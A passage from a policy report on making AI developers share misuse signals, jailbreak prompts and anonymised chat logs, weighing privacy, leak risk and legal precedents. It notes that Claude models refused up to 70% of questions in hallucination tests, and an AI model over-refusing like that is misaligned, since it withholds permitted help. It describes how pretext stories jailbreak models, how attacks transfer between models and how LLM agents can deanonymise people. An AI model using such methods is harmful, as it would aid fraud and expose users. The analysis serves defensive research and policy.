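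Privacy problems seem rare under the Act so far. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines the findings of seven inspectors general, reports no known harm to anyone's privacy in 2023 and 2024. No agency had received a notice that it had failed to remove unrelated personal information. This is reassuring for technical indicators such as server addresses and file hashes, which usually reveal little about anyone's private life, but privacy would be much harder to protect when sharing chatbot conversations.

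### Lantern, step by step

The Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies, runs Lantern, an exchange for fighting the sexual exploitation of children online. Lantern's signals often concern people, so it is closer than the cybersecurity schemes to what a duty on AI developers might involve. OpenAI is already one of its 35 participants.

Suppose a games company finds an adult pressing a child for photographs and trying to move the conversation to a messaging app. The company first acts under its own rules and makes any report that the law requires. It can then upload a signal to Lantern, such as the adult's account name, a code word he used or a description of his behaviour. The messaging company checks its own records for a match and, if it finds one, investigates and decides whether he has broken its rules too. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*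 explains that Lantern does not close accounts automatically.

Simpler signals may contain a hash of a known abuse image or the address of a web page that hosts one. Others contain a good deal of information about a person. The *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, which the coalition commissioned from the consultancy BSR before the public launch, lists names, dates of birth, gender and contact details among the possible contents.

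Governments, police forces, charities and researchers cannot join Lantern. Banks and payment companies can, but they only receive signals. The data sit on ThreatExchange, a platform developed by Meta, which is a founding member of Lantern. AI developers might not accept a system supplied by a rival, which is one argument for an independent clearinghouse.

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the Tech Coalition publishes results. The figures below come from its *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025), *2024 Annual Report* and *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. At least for 2024, they exclude any action taken by the company that uploaded the signal on its own service.

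| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | Almost 300,000 | Nearly 1 million |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted against | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Signals more than tripled between the two years, while recorded actions fell by more than two-thirds, from 244,207 to 76,928. The coalition's summary for 2025 gives more prominence to the total since Lantern began, which is over 350,000 actions.

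The fall does not prove that Lantern is getting worse. Several companies can act on the same signal, and some may do so a year later. Most of the drop was in web addresses, and one unusually large batch in 2024 could explain that. Actions against content more than doubled, but actions against accounts fell by about 69%. It would be useful to know whether the new signals were less accurate, repeated what companies already knew or went unread.

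Even with these doubts, Lantern offers better evidence than the other schemes that sharing leads to action. Its 2025 total of more than 31,000 accounts acted on is substantial. Some of that success may not carry over to AI misuse, because a known abuse image is illegal almost everywhere and a computer can recognise an exact copy, whereas asking an AI to write a bank's fraud alert is legal, common and usually innocent. Lantern's behavioural signals are a better comparison, but the published totals do not show how many actions came from them.

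### Banks that can name their customers

Banks in the United States have more freedom to discuss named people. Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share information about people and organisations that they suspect of money laundering or terrorism. Participation is voluntary, but each institution that takes part must notify the Treasury, renew its notice every year and check that the institution it shares with has also given notice. An institution that follows the rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, including over not telling the customer.

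Suppose Pickering's victims send money to his account at one bank and he moves it to a second bank the same day. The first bank could ask the second who owns the receiving account and where the money went next. The answer might include a name, an address and a list of transfers, which reveals much more than a hash does. Both banks could use this information to decide whether to report him to the authorities or close his account. Neither bank could tell the other whether it had already filed a suspicious activity report, because the law keeps those reports confidential.

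This kind of exchange creates little noise because the first bank can see from the transfer which other bank to ask. AI developers usually have no record that shows them which other developer to ask. A clearinghouse that matched hashes could identify that developer, and the two could then discuss the case directly. The law could then allow them to share more about the few users who matched, without opening up everyone's records.

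There is little public evidence on how well section 314(b) works. The Treasury audit covered technical warnings, not exchanges about customers, and the government does not appear to publish a regular count of the crimes these exchanges uncover. Section 314(b) is mainly useful as a legal precedent, because it shows that Congress has been willing to let competitors share identifiable information about suspects, for a narrow purpose and between registered institutions.

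### Members who take and do not give

Companies in a voluntary exchange have an incentive to free-ride, benefiting from other members' information without contributing any. Contributing takes staff time, creates legal risk and may reveal an embarrassing weakness, while companies can usually receive information without these burdens. The 2015 Act doesn't change this, since under it sharing an indicator gives nobody a right to similar information in return.

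A free-rider does not always do harm. Passing the same warning to one more company takes almost no extra work, and a small developer with no investigations team may protect its users by acting on the warnings it receives. Lantern openly accepts free-riding by banks. But an exchange can come to depend on a few large contributors, which can leave. In 2022 one federal participant that had supplied about 9 million items stopped contributing to CISA's system, and the federal collection shrank by 99%.

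Some exchanges set a minimum level of activity. Lantern has engagement criteria, which 23 of its 31 participants met in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. But a company that must share 1,000 signals a month can easily meet that minimum with signals that are of no use.

A legal duty would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. It could force a reluctant developer to share something, but it could not easily make the developer share its most useful information. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing depends on trust and that companies hold back when it might expose them to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange triggers a duty to report to a regulator. This argument suits the Forum's members, who would rather avoid new duties, but it is still plausible, particularly for early suspicions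 that a company could reasonably keep to itself.

Free-riding among the Forum's six members may be mild, because each has large investigations teams and something to offer. Developers outside the Forum are a bigger problem. A duty to share would matter most if it covered them, but it would then include companies that have little experience of finding misuse and may send poor information at first.

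### Too many warnings

In a cybersecurity audit, DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had recruited more participants to its information exchange but had made limited progress in improving the overall quality of its threat information. One quality problem is noise, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as information that arrives without context, an order of priority or clear relevance to what the recipient has to decide.

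Noisy signals can take up a lot of staff time. If a reviewer needed three minutes for each of the nearly 1 million signals in Lantern in 2025, a company that read them all would need roughly 50,000 hours, or about 25 full-time employees for a year. Companies avoid this by choosing which signals to take in, and software can look for matches before a person reads anything. Automated matching works well for hashes and account names but badly for a line such as "bank-impersonation texts, uploaded contact list", which might match thousands of innocent users of any popular chatbot.

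Pickering's signal would be more useful with some context. The developer could add that he was refused twice before he changed his story, that a person reviewed the conversation and that the contact list looked real. It could also say whether the signal is urgent. Adding this takes longer than uploading a hash, so a duty that measured compliance by the number of signals shared would discourage it.

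BSR recommended that Lantern check signals for quality and relevance and use feedback to alert the Tech Coalition to trends. AI developers could go further and tell the sender whether each signal led to anything. A company whose signals proved wrong nine times out of ten would then find out, and others could give its future signals less weight. BSR also advised the coalition to monitor how well the programme works in languages other than English, which matters for chatbots used worldwide.

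### People shut out of many services at once

Suppose Pickering really was making a training video. One developer bans him by mistake and sends out a signal, and four others then refuse him an account. He has now lost access to every major chatbot, and he may not know that the five decisions are connected. That could be serious if his job depends on these tools. The more companies a duty to share covered, the fewer alternatives he would have.

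Human review is the usual safeguard. Lantern's participants must judge for themselves, and BSR says the programme expects a company to review signals manually and establish that a user broke its own rules before it acts. This works when the second company has its own evidence. If Pickering has never used its chatbot, its reviewer has only the accusation. The fairest response would be to let him in and watch for similar requests, but refusing him is easier. A rule could forbid companies to reject a new user solely because of a signal, perhaps with an exception for the gravest threats.

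Appeals are hard to arrange because Pickering must know that a signal exists to challenge it, and a company may have good reason not to warn a suspect. Section 314(b) protects banks that do not tell the customer. An AI scheme could instead delay the notice, for example until an investigation ends, and let users appeal to the clearinghouse. News of a successful appeal would also have to reach everyone who received the signal. If the first developer restores Pickering's account but the other four never hear of it, he is still shut out of their services. Giving each signal an expiry date would limit the damage when a correction does not reach everyone.

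Audits can find errors that the people affected never learn about. BSR suggested that the coalition look into third-party audits, access for trusted researchers and an advisory board with a range of expertise. An auditor could read the conversations behind a random sample of signals and work out how many signals were wrong. Lantern's totals of accounts and web addresses cannot show this, because a wrongly closed account still counts as an enforcement action. The inspectors general reported no known harm to privacy under the 2015 Act, but they could have missed some, because people are unlikely to complain about an indicator they have never heard of.

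### Why these schemes pass on signals and not whole records

These exchanges mostly share signals, attack methods and other selected information. None appears to transfer whole conversations or customer files in bulk. One explanation is that companies do not need more, since the recipient can use a signal to work out where to look in its own logs. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan user worked this way.

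CISA's experience with classified information also suggests that sharing more sensitive data is not always worthwhile. In 2024 it stopped sharing classified indicators because it decided that the likely successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff time. Secrecy rules caused those costs, but conversations about health and money troubles would also need expensive protection.

The other explanation is that companies may want to exchange richer information but hold back because their lawyers advise it. The Frontier Model Forum says that uncertainty about what companies are allowed to share can undermine an exchange, and it had to set up legal arrangements to satisfy antitrust law before its members could begin sharing. The banks' example also supports this explanation, since they can exchange names and transactions under clear legal protection.

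The cybersecurity record cannot settle the question. The 2015 Act protects companies that share indicators and makes them remove unrelated personal details, so it has never protected anyone who wanted to share whole records. These rules may be why whole records are absent from the exchanges. Daniel's observation that sharing changed little when the Act lapsed applies to indicators, not whole records. Even if a new law removed every legal risk, developers would still have a commercial reason to keep conversations to themselves.

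The people who receive signals are in the best position to say what is missing. A clearinghouse could record how often they ask for the conversation behind a signal, why they want it and why the sender refuses. If investigators regularly abandoned serious cases because a lawyer at another company would not release a short extract, that would be a good argument for a shield covering such extracts in serious cases. If recipients seldom asked for conversations, it would be hard to justify requiring developers to share more.

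## Using pooled attack prompts for testing without spreading them

Most existing exchanges pass on short signals, but a developer needs a jailbreak's wording to test it. The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange whole collections of jailbreaks. Requiring developers to share attack prompts could intrude very little on users, but a collection of working prompts would be just as useful to attackers.

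### How attack prompts improve safeguards

Suppose the developer whose model Rob Pickering fooled with his training-video story removes the names from his prompt and puts it into a shared pool. A second developer can then test whether the prompt gets its own model to write the fraudulent message. If it does, the developer can fix the weakness, add the prompt to a test set and rerun it on every new version, because later training can undo the fix.

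The second developer can also use the prompt to train a misuse classifier. It needs harmless examples that resemble the attack, such as requests from people who really do train bank staff. Without them, the classifier may learn to block anyone who mentions a training video. The developer's red team can then look for variations of the prompt that the repair does not stop.

### What researchers found in two public collections

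Developers rarely publish their logs, so researchers who wanted real conversations had to collect their own. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations that people had held with 25 models on a free website. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged about 5% of them. The team trained a small model on 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories, such as harassment and violence, plus some ordinary messages. They tested it on 110 messages, most of them harmful messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's filter had missed. Training raised the model's score from 0.35 to 0.65, where 1 means catching every violation with no false alarms. GPT-4, then one of the best models available, scored 0.71.

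Zheng and colleagues also built a test from 50 jailbreak conversations in the collection. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the most resistant model and 74% against the least resistant.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published, and collected just over a million conversations in about a year. Two automatic filters together flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, but fewer than 4% were flagged by both. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts already circulating online, and seven of these appeared almost 10,000 times in total. Pooled private logs would have shown a developer how often people used those seven and how often they worked, but little else about them that it could not find on social media.

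Less famous attacks were far more varied. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere sorted the tactics in about 17,000 hostile prompts from the two collections into roughly 5,700 kinds. They found only 66 to 84 kinds in samples of 500 prompts from each of three public datasets for safety training. The smaller samples explain part of the gap, but the real prompts also combined about six tactics each, compared with about two in the datasets. The researchers then had language models combine the tactics into new attacks, and produced 262,000 training examples that included harmless requests resembling attacks.

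### Whether real prompts still add anything

Language models can now write attack prompts in any quantity, which weakens the case for pooling real ones. Anthropic uses synthetic data to train its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the latest system without finding a single method that made it answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

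Anthropic used real conversations to measure false alarms. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude conversations. But measuring false alarms requires ordinary conversations, and a large developer has plenty of its own.

Detectors calibrated on synthetic data can also perform badly in an unfamiliar setting. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) examined a detector for malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Calibrated on synthetic data, it scored 0.97 on a set of simple exchanges but only 0.57 on a set in which agents carried out tasks with tools. Guessing would score 0.5. Researchers had constructed the second set too, so the result does not show that real logs would have closed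 the gap.

Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a similar weakness across 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. One classifier scored 0.996 on new examples from collections it had trained on, but 0.912 on collections it had never seen. It had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from, which helped because several collections contained only attacks or only harmless text. A shared pool would have the same fault if it were built carelessly. For example, if one developer contributed attacks and another ordinary requests, a classifier might learn to tell the two companies' formats apart. A rival's prompts may therefore be more useful for testing a classifier than for training one.

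New attacks are probably more valuable to share than old ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of jailbreaks missed by a detector trained on one month of data rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A detector retrained every week on its own judgements missed only 0.3%, while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in 1,000. This suggests that a developer can largely keep up with changing attacks using its own traffic. The method fails on completely new kinds of attack, so a rival's warning would help most with those. However, the data are from 2023, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

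Real and synthetic prompts also cover different dangers. *PurpCode* (2025) sorted requests for help with cyberattacks into ten categories and found that the real ones were heavily concentrated in one category, while the synthetic and expert-written ones were spread evenly. Real prompts show what people try, and synthetic ones can cover attacks that few people have tried yet. *PurpCode* trained its model on both.

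The best evidence for the safety value of ordinary logs comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. The researchers took the beginning of a real conversation, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and counted how often it misbehaved. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed substantially, this method correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54%, little better than chance, for prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before.

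The method works best when the old conversations resemble the ones the new model will have, so a developer's own recent logs should usually serve it better than a rival's. Estimates from recent ChatGPT logs were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for estimates from WildChat, which is older but public. A small developer with few logs could start with WildChat.

The method also misses rare dangers. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Developers still need collections of attacks to look for such failures. Overall, the research supports pooling new and unusual attack prompts much more than pooling ordinary conversations.

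### How far an attack on one model works on others

A pooled attack prompt helps other developers only if their models share the weakness it exploits. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest, run by Gray Swan AI with the UK AI Security Institute, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. About 62,000 succeeded, and the organisers then tried 4,700 of those attacks on 19 models. Most of the models, including two that had not been in the contest, broke nearly all the rules within 100 attempts at each forbidden behaviour.

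Attacks that beat the best-defended models tended to work on weaker ones too. Developers with the strongest safeguards may therefore contribute the most useful prompts to a pool, though they would get the least in return.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 downloadable models using more than 10,000 attack prompts. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer to a second model if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented ordinary text similarly. Training one model on another's harmless answers made transfer between them more likely, so this kind of training, called distillation, may copy weaknesses along with abilities.

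Contests may exaggerate how well attacks transfer between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a later contest, warns that participants could see a strategy succeed against one model and adapt it for the next. Attacks tailored to one model may also work less well on others. OpenAI (2025) took conversations in which its red-teamers had gotten its own models to break their instructions, and replayed them on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The Claude models resisted slightly better than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had expected because the red-teamers had aimed the attacks at its own models.

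It is less clear how easily attacks transfer between newer models. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, report that people still find ways to break the most advanced models with universal jailbreaks, methods that work for a wide range of harmful requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. The other two models apparently held up better.

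One likely reason for the difference is that an attack may now have to get past separate classifiers as well as the model's own training. Developers build these classifiers independently, so a prompt that gets past one company's classifier may be blocked by another's. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how well attacks transfer between the models released in autumn 2026.

### When sharing lowers the total harm

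In a simple model, the risk of a leak rises with the number of developers who receive an attack prompt. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak, repairs its own model, and considers sending the prompt to 20 others whose models have the same weakness. If each recipient independently has a chance p of leaking the prompt, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2% and n is 20, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The chance is about 10% with five recipients and 64% with 50.

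Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how quickly the recipients repair their models. Assume a few attackers already know the jailbreak and do one unit of harm per day on each unrepaired model. A developer that receives the prompt repairs its model in 10 days, while one that doesn't takes 90 days to find and repair the weakness alone. Any leak happens on the first day, the worst case, and makes the daily harm several times greater. Developers who weren't sent the prompt learn of the weakness from the leak and then also need 10 days to repair their models.

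The table adds a fourth option, in which only a clearinghouse holds the prompt. The clearinghouse tests all 20 models and tells each developer the result. Repairs take 20 days because the developers don't see the prompt.

| Who receives the prompt | Chance of a leak | Total harm if a leak makes misuse 10 times greater | Total harm if a leak makes misuse 50 times greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 1,800 | 1,800 |
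| Five of the 20 developers | 10% | 1,460 | 2,230 |
| All 20 developers | 33% | 800 | 3,460 |
| Only a clearinghouse | 2% | 470 | 790 |

Telling all 20 developers cuts the total harm by more than half if a leak makes misuse 10 times greater, but nearly doubles the harm if a leak makes misuse 50 times greater. The break-even point is about 25 times. In general, telling all the developers lowers the harm if the repair time without sharing, divided by the repair time with sharing, is greater than 1 + L(k − 1), where L is the chance of a leak and k is how many times greater a leak makes misuse.

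The clearinghouse does best in both cases, even with slower repairs. But it would be a tempting target for thieves, so its chance of a leak might be higher than 2%. In the more dangerous case, it would still do better than telling nobody if that chance stayed below about 7%.

All these figures are invented, and the repair times matter greatly. If one of the 20 developers took 60 days, the harm from telling everyone in the less dangerous case would rise by a quarter, to about 1,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but Google has said that such problems need long-term work. Some recipients may not try to fix the problem at all. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed Elon Musk's xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

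A developer that receives attack prompts but never fixes its model adds to the risk of a leak without reducing the harm. The same is largely true of a developer whose model people have already downloaded, because it cannot fix their copies. A sharing requirement could therefore limit access to new prompts to developers with a record of fixing their models quickly.

### Wide sharing or a small circle

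Defenders who want wide sharing argue that secrecy mainly hinders other defenders. Attackers already trade prompts. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, points out that some jailbreakers post their methods on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If a prompt is already circulating freely, leaking it does almost no further harm. In that case, telling all 20 developers in the model above would cut the harm to a ninth, because each weakness would last 10 days instead of 90.

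The case for sharing attack prompts with only a small group is stronger when the attacks are hard to find. In tests of Anthropic's older classifiers, red-teamers took an average of 27 hours to find each jailbreak that worked on every test question. Against an improved version, the only one they found took 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues add that some expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme also broke a later version, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. A leak would give such jailbreaks to people who might never have found them on their own.

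These arguments are compatible because they apply to different prompts. A developer could widely share prompts that are already public but be much more cautious with a new method for getting help with biological weapons. Pickering's training-video story is easy to invent and does limited damage, so sharing it widely would carry little risk.

### Ways to share less than the prompt

As the most basic precaution, a developer that discovers a jailbreak fixes its own model before telling anyone else. The public learns about the jailbreak only after the other affected developers have had time to fix theirs. Cybersecurity researchers have traditionally given companies a few months to fix flaws before publishing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to notify all affected developers at once and set a deadline. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms, while the full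 prompts and any harmful answers stayed confidential.

A scheme can also give different groups different levels of access. Developers with a vulnerable model would receive the wording of the prompt, other developers would receive a description of the weakness, and the public would see the number of jailbreaks and how long each company took to fix them. This reduces n in the leak calculation while still giving the wording to every developer that needs to fix its model.

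Developers could share classifiers trained on attack prompts instead of the prompts themselves. The recipient could block an attack without holding a readable copy of it. Fomin's findings suggest that such a classifier may work less well on another company's traffic, so the recipient would have to test it first. The sender might also be reluctant to give a competitor a tool that was expensive to build.

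Sharing only test results exposes the least. The organisers of the 2025 contest planned to keep their benchmark as a private leaderboard, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training their models to pass that particular test. But a developer that learns only that its model failed may not know how to fix it. The clearinghouse could then release a few examples to that developer alone.

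### Reporting a flaw once

Many jailbreaks come from outside researchers, so a duty that covered only what developers find in their own logs would miss them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes three proposals by Longpre and colleagues at MIT, Stanford and other institutions. The first is a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of good conduct for researchers. The second is legal protection, so that companies would not sue researchers or close their accounts for testing in good faith. The third is a coordination centre that would pass reports to everyone affected and keep a public record of what developers did about them.

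They have since built part of this system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It is a website where a researcher fills in one form and chooses which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive it. They say reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more without it. In July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

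Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether participants may tell a second developer that its model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks explicitly lets them do so. A law could extend that permission to all such programmes, which would be a much smaller step than requiring developers to share logs.

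### Testing a rival's model without its logs

Developers can also learn about weaknesses by testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests, and both published the results that August. Neither needed the other's logs, and a company can run such tests without giving its rival the prompts.

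OpenAI tested how well the Claude models followed instructions, resisted jailbreaks, and avoided inventing facts or scheming. On one set of jailbreaks, the Claude models appeared slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the difference came from the automatic grader's mistakes. A clearinghouse that reported only scores could easily pass on such mistakes. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for invented facts, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

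OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests had covered some unusual situations and had mostly confirmed its existing research priorities. It also warned against sweeping conclusions, because the tests were deliberately difficult and did not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Such tests could show that a rival's model would write Pickering's message, but not whether anyone had asked it to.

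The exchange was voluntary and depended on each company letting the other use its models. Engadget reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month, after OpenAI allegedly broke its terms of service while building new models. A law could require developers to let rivals run safety tests even during such disputes, as long as the rivals did not train their own models on the answers.

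## Removing identity from conversations before they are shared

If tests of a rival's model are not enough, a law might require developers to exchange whole conversations. It would probably require them to remove users' identities first. Developers could start by deleting names, phone numbers and account details, but the rest of the conversation may identify the user just as well.

Common details can identify a person when they are combined. Rob Pickering is behind with the rent, as many people are, but far fewer of them also have a mother on dialysis. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that a ZIP code, a birth date and a gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. A long conversation usually contains many more details than these three.

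### AOL and Netflix

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 people for researchers to study. It had replaced each username with a number, but all of one person's searches carried the same number. Two New York Times reporters read the searches of user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. They tracked down Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who recognised the searches as her own. AOL had already withdrawn the file, but other people had copied it. OpenAI (2025) cited the episode in a court filing against the New York Times.

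In 2006 Netflix, then a film-rental company, published about 100 million anonymous ratings by some 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that 99% of the records could be singled out by someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They also matched a few records to public reviews on the film site IMDb. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010.

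The AOL reporters had to read the searches themselves, which is slow. Narayanan and Shmatikov used a program, but it compared columns of ratings and would not have worked on conversations. Identifying anonymous writers therefore took too much work, so most stayed anonymous.

### Identifying people with language models

Language models have removed much of the work of identifying people from anonymised text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between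 $1 and $4.

A second test used material closer to a chatbot log. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews in which an AI asked scientists how they used AI in their work. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of those answers correct, although they could not fully verify them. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work under their own names, whereas Pickering has probably published nothing about his mother's dialysis.

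A rival developer, however, would not need to search the web. If Pickering also uses its chatbot, it already has his name and card details, and perhaps another conversation about the rent. It could compare the shared logs with its own. Lermen and colleagues also tested this kind of matching by trying to connect 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among 89,000 on Hacker News. One model summarised each person's posts, software shortlisted the 100 most similar accounts, and two more models chose the best candidate and checked it. When the system was set to guess only if it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time, it found 45% of the matches, while a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

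The success rate fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. Under a looser standard, which required 90% of guesses to be correct, the system found 68% of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolated a rate of 27% for 100 million accounts, roughly the scale of a large chatbot. That is far beyond their data, and they warn that people who link their own accounts are probably easier to identify than most. Even a much lower rate would expose many people if developers shared millions of conversations.

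People are easier to identify the more they have written. In a test on Reddit film discussions, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Developers could therefore reduce the risk by sharing single conversations without a code linking them to the user's other conversations. But that would also make it harder for a safety team to notice a user who comes back every night with a different story.

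### What people tell chatbots

A stranger who identifies the person who wrote a chat may learn a lot about them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives examples such as "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship". It worries that people will stop asking such questions if they expect others to read them.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Even routine tasks like these can reveal personal details because people paste in whole letters and files. The researchers also found conversations about drug use and sexual preferences that a search for names and numbers would not flag as sensitive. WildChat's users had agreed to publication, so people who think they are talking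 privately may disclose more.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case has already forced one developer to hand over conversations in bulk. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI on its articles, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. The news publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million.

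In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with the users' identities removed. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports that she had ordered the company that May to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. Demands for logs can therefore lead to companies being told to store more of them.

OpenAI had begun preparing the sample in August. It had to decompress each conversation and remove names, contact details and numbers that could identify someone. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) called the work "technically complicated" and said it expected to finish at the end of November. Its witnesses said the process was not designed to remove private facts that did not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. For example, the process would have removed Pickering's name and his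 list of phone numbers but left in the mention of his mother's dialysis.

OpenAI proposed to search the sample for passages from the plaintiffs' works, hand over only the conversations that contained them, and use classifiers to produce statistics about the rest. The plaintiffs' expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this narrow sense, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had so far successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chat logs, which contained the same sort of private information. The technology blog Techdirt objected to the order too, calling "anonymized data" a "gibberish term" in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*.

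Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were "sincere" but thought the order placed little burden on users. The parties had already reduced tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI was removing users' identities, and a protective order limited how the plaintiffs could use the data. She considered even conversations without news articles relevant, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, writing that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That test is lenient, so his decision does not mean he would have issued the same orders himself.

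Ten days later Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, 2026). In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The parties were to discuss privacy protections for these conversations in a confidential meeting.

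In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting billions of conversations, replacing millions in the sample, and concealing for two years that it could search its logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said it was defending its users' privacy, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the copyright claims could be decided without a trial.

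The case is a poor precedent for a sharing duty in one respect, because the logs went to lawyers and experts for a single lawsuit, whereas a sharing duty would repeatedly send them to competitors. But the dispute shows how hard such a duty would be to enforce. A developer that does not want to share can redact heavily and cite privacy, and nobody can tell whether it has gone too far without seeing the originals. An independent reviewer would have to compare a sample of the redacted conversations with the unredacted ones.

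### Redaction

Redaction can mean deleting a detail, replacing it with a label such as "[phone number]", or making it vaguer. Labels preserve more of the meaning, so a reader can still follow Pickering's conversation if "[bank]" replaces the bank's name. But if labels replace all 212 phone numbers, a second developer can't check that the list was real, which was one of the best reasons to suspect him.

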